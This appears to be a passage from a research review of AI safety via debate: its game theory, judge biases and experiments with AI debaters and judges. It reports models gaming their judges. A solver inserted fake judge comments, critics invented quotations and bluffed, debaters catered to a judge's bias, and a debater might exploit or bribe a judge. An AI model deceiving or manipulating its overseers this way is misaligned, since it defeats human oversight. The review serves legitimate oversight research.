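- Second agent: −(1/(3η) − 1/2)*D*²

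Here η is a small positive number that the developer chooses. When η is 0.1, the first agent chooses 50.75 mg and the second 49.25 mg. Reducing η brings both as close to 50 mg as the developer likes.

The biases can be calculated from the remaining disagreement, because in equilibrium *D* is always η times the difference between the biases. Here the doses differ by 1.5 mg, so the biases differ by 15 mg, and the known relationship between them implies that one is 10 mg upward and the other 5 mg downward. The rewards correct for these biases automatically, without the developer learning the right dose.

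Bergemann and colleagues allow more complicated relationships between the biases, but the developer must know the relationship, and the biases must point in opposite directions. The best way to couple rewards when the biases could be anything is an open problem. If both agents preferred 60 mg, both would choose it, and the rewards would not correct them because there would be no disagreement to penalize.

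## What happens when the judge takes arguments at face value?

Even when the debaters' interests are perfectly opposed, debate works only if the judge reaches the right verdict when one of them shows the truth. Milgrom and Roberts found that rivalry can make up for a judge's lack of strategic sense, but the judge still has to understand the evidence.

### What a rival spares the judge

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* points out that when a consultant, the judge's only adviser, mentions no contrary evidence, the judge can hardly tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it. In the paper's experiment, the most common cause of wrong verdicts in consultancy was the judge's failure to draw out key evidence. In a debate, the judge can leave that job to the rival debater. Most wrong verdicts in the debates came about because the debater with the right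 answer argued poorly, often by choosing weak quotations.

The first step of the minimax argument still works only if the judge recognises decisive evidence once an advocate has shown it, and sticks to the right decision whatever the other side adds. Irving and colleagues saw that this could be hard. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. Under their rules, one exposed flaw should be enough to beat Bob, but the judge may still believe the convincing point. They suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

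Selection neglect is the least damaging of the several ways a judge can fall short of this. As in the example with three drug trials, the minimax argument still holds fully for a judge with selection neglect if the debaters have room to show all the evidence.

Misjudging a single claim is more serious. Suppose the judge reads one negative trial as positive. If all three trials were negative, the rival can still win with the other two. If only two were negative, the rival needs both and loses because the judge misread one. The argument therefore holds despite a misjudged claim only when the side that deserves to win has enough other evidence.

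The judge may also respond to things that aren't evidence, such as fluent writing, speaking order or a belief they already held. The argument still holds if decisive evidence outweighs these influences. Some may cancel out, since an honest debater can write as fluently as a liar. They do lasting damage if they help false answers more than true ones, or if they leave too little room for evidence.

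### Two debaters tell the truth, three agree on a lie

Sornwanee also studies a game with several debaters, in which the judge is the trusting listener from the single-adviser example. For each piece of evidence presented for an answer, the judge adds 1 to that answer's score, or 1 + λ if the answer is true. The debaters name their answers in turn, each after hearing the earlier ones. If they all agree, the judge must accept their answer. Otherwise, each debater presents one piece of evidence per round for its own answer, and the judge picks the answer with the highest score. One of the debaters who backed the judge's answer, chosen at random, wins 1.

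Suppose λ is 0.1 and each debater loses 0.1 if the judge is right, so they all slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. If two debaters disagree, the true answer gains 1.1 points per round and the false one gains 1, so the true answer eventually wins. If the judge initially gives it a probability of only 10%, this takes 22 rounds.

Alice answers first and Bob second, so we solve the game by starting with Bob's choice and working backwards.

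| Alice's answer | Bob's payoff if he tells the truth | Bob's payoff if he lies |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| False | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Bob does better by telling the truth, whatever Alice has said. Alice can foresee this, so she expects to get −0.1 if she lies and 0.4 if she tells the truth. Both therefore tell the truth, although each would get 0.5 if both lied.

If a third debater, Carol, joins and answers last, the majority always wins. Two debaters who back the false answer add 2 points to its score in each round, while one who backs the true answer adds only 1.1.

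| Alice's and Bob's answers | Carol's payoff if she tells the truth | Carol's payoff if she lies |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.23 | −0.1 |
| One true, one false | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Both false | 0 | 0.33 |

If Alice and Bob disagree, Carol decides the result. She has an even chance of winning on either side, so her slight preference for a wrong verdict leads her to lie. Bob expects this. If Alice has told the truth, he gets 0.23 by agreeing with her and 0.5 by lying, because Carol will join him. If Alice has lied, he gets 0.33 by agreeing with her and nothing by telling the truth. Bob therefore lies in either case, and so does Carol. Alice would be alone if she told the truth, so she lies as well. All three give the false answer, and the judge never hears any evidence.

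Sornwanee proves that this pattern holds for any number of debaters, *n*, if there are two possible answers and enough rounds. An even number of debaters tell the truth and an odd number lie, provided that λ is below 1/*n* and the preference for a wrong verdict is worth less than 1/*n*² of a win. The pattern reverses if the false answer is slightly easier to support and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right. So an even number of debaters give the answer that is easier to support, and an odd number give the answer they prefer the judge to accept, however weak that preference is.

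A false answer backed by more debaters beats the true one here because the judge counts every piece of evidence as new and independent, even when two debaters are making the same case. With three debaters, a lone truthful one could win only if λ were above 1, meaning that each piece of evidence for the truth counted for more than two against it. If the judge instead heard the same amount of evidence for each answer, however many debaters backed it, a lone truthful debater would win and all three would tell the truth.

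The result for three debaters doesn't contradict the minimax argument, which covers only two opposed sides. A third debater can gain by joining one of the others. The model's debaters also can't attack each other's evidence, which is a large part of debate. They can only support their own answers.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

Whether a judge's mistakes are random or systematic matters more than how many there are. Suppose a judge in the drug example misreads each trial result one time in ten, at random. A judge who sees all three results decides about 14% of cases wrongly. If nine such judges vote and their misreadings are independent, they decide less than 1% of cases wrongly.

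Now suppose that judges read two of the trials perfectly, but the report on trial 3 is so badly written that every judge thinks its result is positive, even after the rival objects. Each judge then approves a quarter of all drugs by mistake. A panel of nine does no better, and adding more judges would not help, because they would all misread the same report.

Training widens the gap between random misreadings and shared mistakes. Random misreadings add noise to the reward, but a debater can't plan around them. A shared mistake gives one side a reliable way to win, and training reinforces whatever wins. If the drug company could choose how to write up its trials, it would learn to write all three like trial 3, and the judge would approve every drug. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when their critics learned to write longer and longer arguments for a judge that favored length. *Automated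 Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) includes a similar prediction, that the mistakes AI agents still make in alignment research will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call this kind of exploitation "judge hacking" in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Kovařík and Carey had earlier warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or try bribery or threats. For a bribe to work, the judge only has to believe that the debater could pay it.

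Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each of *K* judges is wrong with probability *e*, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, gives the variance of the panel's error as *e*(1 − *e*)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ]/*K*. If ρ is 0.5, nine judges reduce this variance only as much as 1.8 independent judges would, and however many judges are added, the reduction never exceeds that from two independent ones. The best three-model panel in *SLMJury* was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single model in its panel beat the panel as a whole, because the other models mostly added weaker votes that repeated the same errors.

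### What sways judges in practice

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much rhetorical tactics sway human judges. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used a tactic: anchoring the judge on early information, including a logical fallacy, using needless jargon or writing more. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

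The tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for single tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but the study was too small to establish the effect of any one of them. Liu and colleagues had kept only debates in which the tactic swayed at least one of six AI judges, so their figure describes tactics that had already shown some promise. The debaters used the tactics because they were instructed to, and the study did not test whether training would produce them. It also did not test debates in which both sides used them, which would be needed to assess the minimax argument.

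Only 30% of people could say which side had used a tactic. They chose that side 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. Noticing a tactic may have made people discount it. But they were asked to identify the side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they already disbelieved it.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each, so part of the gap may come from some culprits being easier to identify than others.

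An AI judge showed the opposite tendency in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), in which four models debated 145 questions of morality and opinion in front of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker, who could answer everything and had the last word, won far more than half the debates in five of the six pairings. This is a problem for protocols in which one debater replies to the other, because the judge may favor the last speaker regardless of the quality of the reply.

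In that study, the researchers also first asked each model for its view of a question several times, in different wordings, and kept only questions on which every model was consistent. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This gives some support to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the questions had no agreed right answers, and a debater that sincerely believes something false would have the same advantage. When another AI model compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own belief as clearer and more relevant, so a judge who rewards those qualities could favor the insincere side.

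The debaters also catered to the judge. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's own view, the model often chose to defend the side the judge would favor. It rarely abandoned its own view when it knew nothing about the judge. If both debaters can choose their answers and know the judge's bias, they may choose the same answer, leaving nobody to argue for the alternative.

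Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the same answer in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whoever was arguing. The researchers suspect that its prior beliefs influenced many verdicts. Another explanation is that one answer was often much easier to defend, as in a scenario about whether a judge should take a bribe.

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues tested the effect of prior belief more directly, on factual questions. They told AI judges to hold either a correct or a mistaken general view of a topic, then showed them a debate about a detail of it. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it had been assigned the correct view, but fell from 13% to 8% when it had been assigned the mistaken one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the mistaken view rose from 4% to 20%. The judges may have kept their views partly because they were following instructions, which asked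 them to stay true to the assigned view but also to revise it if they heard strong reasons.

In Sornwanee's model, an unfavourable prior belief only delays persuasion, because enough evidence always outweighs it. But a judge who interprets each new argument in light of that belief may never be persuaded, however long the debate.

People also have beliefs about the AI system itself. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people read a model's answers to hard questions about law, surgery and an invented language, then checked them online. They became more confident in the answers after checking, even when the answers were wrong. The procedure was simpler than debate. In a debate between two copies of one model, a judge can't defer to both, but a judge who learned which answer the model favored could still defer to that one.

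### Helping the judge

Some of these problems have simple remedies. A developer can avoid revealing which answer the model prefers. If both debaters write each round at the same time, the developer can show the debate to different judges in both orders and average the verdicts. If the debaters take turns, the developer has to run a new debate with the speaking order reversed, because the second speaker's replies make no sense before the arguments they answer.

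Training judges is slower. Michael and colleagues propose hiring skilled people who are not experts in the subject, giving them calibration training and continuous feedback, and using their verdicts to train an AI judge. A calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Feedback requires questions with known answers, so the training helps only if the judges' skill carries over to questions whose answers are unknown.

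Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing checklists and explicit criteria from courts and debating competitions, so that judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before they decide. Judges who mentioned physical evidence in explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Directing all judges to such evidence might help, but the judges who mentioned it may have been more careful to begin with, and so more likely to look for it.

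A developer could also pool judges, let them discuss a case, or give more weight to confident verdicts, as UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* proposes. The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues offers some support for the last idea. Human judges were right 61% of the time after a debate, but 74% of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 left only 28% of the verdicts and barely improved accuracy. Confidence may also become less informative once debaters train against it, because they would then gain by making judges confident as well as by persuading them. In the same study, a single consultant made people more confident without making them more accurate.

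Discussion can make judgments worse if the judges are too similar. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. In panels that mixed models and assigned personalities, minority judges gave up correct answers 19% of the time and wrong ones 26% of the time. Diverse panels may therefore correct some shared mistakes, although these results don't separate the effect of the models from that of the personalities.

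Another approach is to have the judge rule on only one small claim, which leaves less text to be impressed by and fewer arguments to weigh. But the whole verdict then depends on that ruling, so a dishonest debater gains by steering the debate towards a claim that people reliably get wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains that asking the same question enough times can remove random noise, but avoiding a systematic error requires asking different questions.

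That post, from UK AISI, sketches a protocol for doing so. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may reject up to, say, 1% of all the questions that a human judge could face. If the debate reaches a rejected question, Bob supplies the answer himself. Alice can then win only if her argument would survive mistakes on any 1% of questions. Since the list of rejected questions is too long for Bob to write out, a frozen copy of him labels each question as rejected or not, and the protocol samples questions at random to check that the copy doesn't reject too many.

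It is hard to decide which set of questions the 1% should be a share of. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters might bring them almost nothing but questions from that 1%. The developer can see which questions the debaters bring, but still has to assume how often people get them wrong. For some questions, people's answers could be compared with better ones produced with more time and expertise. One reader of the post also objected that Bob might reject every question relevant to Alice's claim, since any single topic is a tiny part of everything people could be asked. Alice would then lose even if her claim were true.

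## What do experiments with AI debaters and judges show?

Experiments can show whether a rival debater helps a real judge, but each tests only some of the economists' conditions. So far, debate has helped most reliably when the debaters can quote evidence that the judge doesn't have. Results are more mixed when the judge has all the evidence but can't do the reasoning.

In most of these studies, researchers prompt language models to argue for a side but don't reward them for winning. The studies therefore show how judges respond to hearing both sides, but not whether competition makes debaters honest. A few recent studies do train debaters to win.

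### When the judge lacks evidence

Early experiments tested judges on stories that only the debaters could read. Reviewing this work, Kenton and colleagues note that one- or two-turn debates between people did not help judges significantly. Michael and colleagues later found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

By 2024, AI debaters were doing better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, judges chose between two answers to each question, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the judges' accuracy with the most persuasive debaters in the study.

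| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

This is the closest AI debate has come to a disclosure game. Both debaters have read the whole story, just as most economic models assume equally informed advocates, and they defend opposite answers. The judge knows little beyond what the debaters choose to show. A program checks their quotations, so they can select evidence but not forge it, and the judge only needs to understand ordinary prose.

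The gain therefore seems to come largely from disclosure. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. This suggests some of the benefit comes from finding the relevant evidence rather than checking arguments better.

### When the judge lacks ability

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison to maths, coding, logic and questions that involve images, using judges that were weaker models than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. But when no text was hidden from the judge, the gains were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

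Debaters can quote evidence the judge hasn't seen, but a judge may still lack the skill to assess their arguments. If two debaters disagree about a step in a proof, a judge who couldn't follow the step alone may not be able to tell whose explanation is right.

Testing this properly also requires a debater that can lie well. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to have people with no programming experience judge what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped the design after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. An honest debater's win over such a weak opponent is little evidence of how debate would work against a capable liar.

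Debaters that choose their own answers avoid this problem but may both be wrong. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that such debates did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 tests on coding and reasoning. Showing the judge only the debaters' answers, without any arguments, worked at least as well as debate or consultancy. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse plausible-sounding answers, and reading the debate made them more likely to do so.

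Elasky and colleagues then tested a different format. One model proposes an answer and argues for it, and a second copy of the model acts as critic and says whether it agrees. A weaker model, which can see the whole problem, judges whether the answer is correct. They compared this format with open consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its own answer without a critic. They used 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles.

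The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. The last column shows, for consultancy and then for debate, how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked something out for themselves.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
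| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last two changes in score are too small to distinguish from chance, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion. Because the critic's ability and the judge's checking varied together, the study cannot separate their effects, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

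Most of the gain came from spotting errors. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds after the critic's first message made no measurable difference. On the programming tasks, giving the judge two independent consultants did not close the gap with debate, so simply hearing more argument doesn't explain the result.

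However, this critic was more like an honest reviewer than an advocate, because it was free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win. Where debate worked, the judge roughly matched the critic, scoring within three points of it. The study doesn't show what would happen if the critic had a reason to mislead.

Good test questions are also becoming scarcer as models get stronger. An experiment needs questions that the judge finds hard but whose answers the researchers can trust. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up to this work, reports that the researchers abandoned several coding and maths benchmarks because the answer keys were often wrong. Their models had already solved nearly everything in several others.

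### Should the experts compete at all?

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested whether opposed interests are necessary by having experts cooperate. They gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two pairs of strong models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They kept the 620 cases in which the models in a pair disagreed and exactly one was right. A much weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then gave the final answer.

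In the debates, each expert had to defend its original answer for up to five turns. In the cooperative version, the experts looked for the precise source of their disagreement, and each could switch to the other's answer. The study also tested two consultants who argued for their answers without seeing each other's arguments.

| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
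| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 62.1% |

On average, the judge did no better after a debate than by guessing between the two experts' answers, one of which was always right. Accuracy was still much higher than without debate, but that comparison is misleading because the unaided judge had to choose from all the options rather than two. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, accuracy after debate was between 33% and 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

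Always trusting the better expert in each pair would have given an average accuracy of 64.6%, slightly more than cooperation achieved. A user wouldn't necessarily know which expert was better, but the figure suggests that the discussion mainly let the better-informed model prevail. Cooperation's advantage over separate consultants came entirely from the pair of GLM and Kimi, where its accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 54.6%. For GPT-4o and Claude, separate consultants did better, with 59.3% compared with 56.5% for cooperation.

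The judge hardly mattered in the cooperative version. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. That works well if the experts want the judge to be right, as Jiang and colleagues assume. Economists wouldn't expect the judge to need competition when interests are aligned this way. But if both experts preferred the same false answer, this judge would almost certainly accept it. Irving and colleagues rejected a shared reward for debaters because of this risk.

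The experiment doesn't settle whether to train AI systems to compete or to cooperate, because none of the models received a reward for winning or for cooperating, and stronger judges did about three or four points better with debate than with cooperation. The results do show that instructing two models to disagree can confuse a weak judge more than it helps.

### Judges who already have an opinion

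Judges in the story experiments had no strong opinions about the questions, but people judging AI systems on science or policy often will. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people assessed claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to relevant sources. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, and the judges gave a verdict before and after each one.

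Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views were 71% accurate after debate, compared with 56% after consultancy. Sceptics were also more accurate after debate, at 69% compared with 64%, but that difference could be due to chance.

The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which strongly affects the comparison with debate. Combining the study's figures shows that judges ended up right in 84% of sessions with a truthful consultant and 37% with an untruthful one, compared with 70% in debates. If judges responded the same way to a consultant that was truthful more often, consultancy would overtake debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful when the judge has good reason to doubt a lone adviser.

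In this study, debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning correct views. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a right verdict to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate was not significantly better than consultancy at correcting judges who started out wrong. The gain probably came from disclosure as well as from hearing two sides, because debaters presented conflicting evidence more often than consultants did.

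People's confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than people scored after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several experiments on unfamiliar scientific developments, such as mirror life, which would be made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Each person judged one question. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short rounds, using its existing knowledge. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

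The experiment can't establish that debate works as well as those figures suggest. The debate group started out less accurate, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not far above 50%. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With so few judges, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. Voting helped more than debate alone did. When groups voted after the debate, with more weight for confident members, they were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% when the researchers combined their earlier answers in the same way.

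Groups were no more accurate after discussing the debate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after. Carro and colleagues also asked some people a related question that the debate had not covered. These people were right 58.4% of the time, which is too close to 50% for the study to show that what they had learned from the debate helped them answer it.

AI judges responded less consistently. When Carro and colleagues didn't assign them a particular belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance, and three other large models changed little or not significantly. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 47.5%. A judge that already answers most questions correctly has little to gain from hearing the true and false sides argued equally well, and a weak judge may be easily persuaded to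 abandon correct answers.

AI judges did better on the COVID-19 claims. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debate, about as often as people. When the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of individual participants, it reached 78.5% if the debaters also knew these details and 77.3% if they didn't. Because the debaters had sources, this was again closer to a test of disclosure than of hard reasoning.

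The judge's ability seems to matter a great deal. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the strength of judges and debaters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests for common misconceptions. Judges performed better as their general ability rose, while the debaters' performance stayed flat. The researchers expected the flat result because the debaters compete against each other. The experiment assumed both debaters would try to win.

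### What changes when debaters train to win?

When judges could not read the story being debated, they were more accurate if the debaters were more persuasive. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found this without training the debaters, by having models write several arguments and using the most persuasive one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train the debaters, again with text that the judge could not see, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. These results fit the minimax argument, since both sides become more skilled but only one has the better evidence.

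Kenton and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on reasoning. In their maths experiment, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to play both solver and critic, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The solver's reward was the share of eight judgments in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so their payoffs were exactly opposed. They mainly compared this setup with a solver trained without a critic, which resembles open consultancy.

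| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Solver and judge | 72.6% |
| Solver, critic and judge | 74.7% |
| Solver rewarded for answers known to be correct | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between relying on the judge alone and knowing the right answers. The gain was small, at two percentage points, but debate also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued. Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. It began inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training, so avoiding this decline may matter more than the higher peak.

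The rival critic made the solver more accurate but did not become honest itself. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but they learned during training to attack nearly every solution. They pointed out steps that the solver had in fact skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and bluffed. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment in which the solver became more accurate even though the critic learned to mislead the judge with baseless criticism. Critics that attack every solution can still improve the solver if correct solutions survive the attacks more often than wrong ones.

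Debate helped only when the critic was a rival that learned alongside the solver. In preliminary runs with a fixed critic from another model, debate did no better than training without a critic. When the judge saw two solutions side by side, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster, so the gain came from criticism rather than from seeing a second answer.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different conclusion about training the critic. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. It then selected the solutions the judge liked best, to imitate training the solver, and the most damaging critiques, to imitate training the critic. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy when there was no critique. Adding a critique prevented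 this, but the most damaging critiques worked no better than ordinary ones.

The two results may be compatible. Picking the best of ten or twenty solutions is a much weaker test of a critic than full training, in which a solver has thousands of chances to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses. The main results also covered only 28 problems, partly because each cost about $500, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from a better critic. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped on programming and logic but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

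Kenton and colleagues also checked whether training had settled by pitting solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other. Later versions beat earlier ones at first, but after about 40% of training the results were fairly stable, with no clear sign that the players were cycling through the same strategies. This suggests that training had settled, though not necessarily on the right strategies.

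Instructing the solver to give wrong answers made surprisingly little difference. It soon learned in training to ignore the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The same happened without a critic, so rivalry with the critic wasn't the cause. A model that had acquired a harmful goal through earlier training might be much harder to change.

Prover-estimator debate, a more elaborate protocol, has done badly so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to debate about long reading passages under this protocol. They updated the estimator five times for each prover update, following Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to let the estimator keep up. The models still learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful.

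Guan and Hou attribute the result to a mismatch between what is best in equilibrium and what a model can learn, not merely to the size of the models. But both players were versions of Llama 3.2 with only a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The theory also requires arguments that survive small errors in their sub-claims. To reflect this, the researchers took a majority vote on each final sub-claim, which reduces random mistakes in that ruling but doesn't make the whole argument more robust. Larger models and more suitable questions might give a different result.

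### Could these studies have detected an obfuscated argument?

None of them could have done so reliably. The physics debates of 2019 and 2020 are still the main experimental evidence that debaters can hide a flaw from an opponent who knows the answer is wrong.

The story experiments are unlikely to produce obfuscated arguments, because the honest debater can usually look up the line that exposes a lie. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that on other questions the best arguments on both sides might be too complex for the judge, which would lead to a stalemate. The experts in Jiang and colleagues' study defended answers they had reached themselves, so neither was trying to hide an error. Elasky and colleagues say the theory of obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their format. Guan and Hou used a protocol designed to resist obfuscation, but they applied it to reading questions they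 assumed anyone could answer from the passage.

Kenton and colleagues' solver did have a reason to obfuscate, and it learned to skip steps. But the study measured only whether the final answer was right and whether the judge assessed it correctly, so when a wrong answer won, the results did not show whether the critic had missed the flaw, explained it badly or failed to convince a stubborn judge. The judge also had to rule on the answer rather than the reasoning. An answer can be right despite a false step, so even after the critic exposed one, the judge might have had to solve the problem again.

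An experiment to detect obfuscation would have to measure separately whether the honest debater knows an answer is wrong, whether it can find the false step, and whether the judge recognises that step when someone points to it. An obfuscated argument would prevent the debater only from finding the false step.

One of Kenton and colleagues' additional experiments comes close to this. They trained a critic with access to the correct answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. But when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. It could detect that an answer was wrong long before it could reliably convince the judge, though the experiment did not establish whether it could locate the error.
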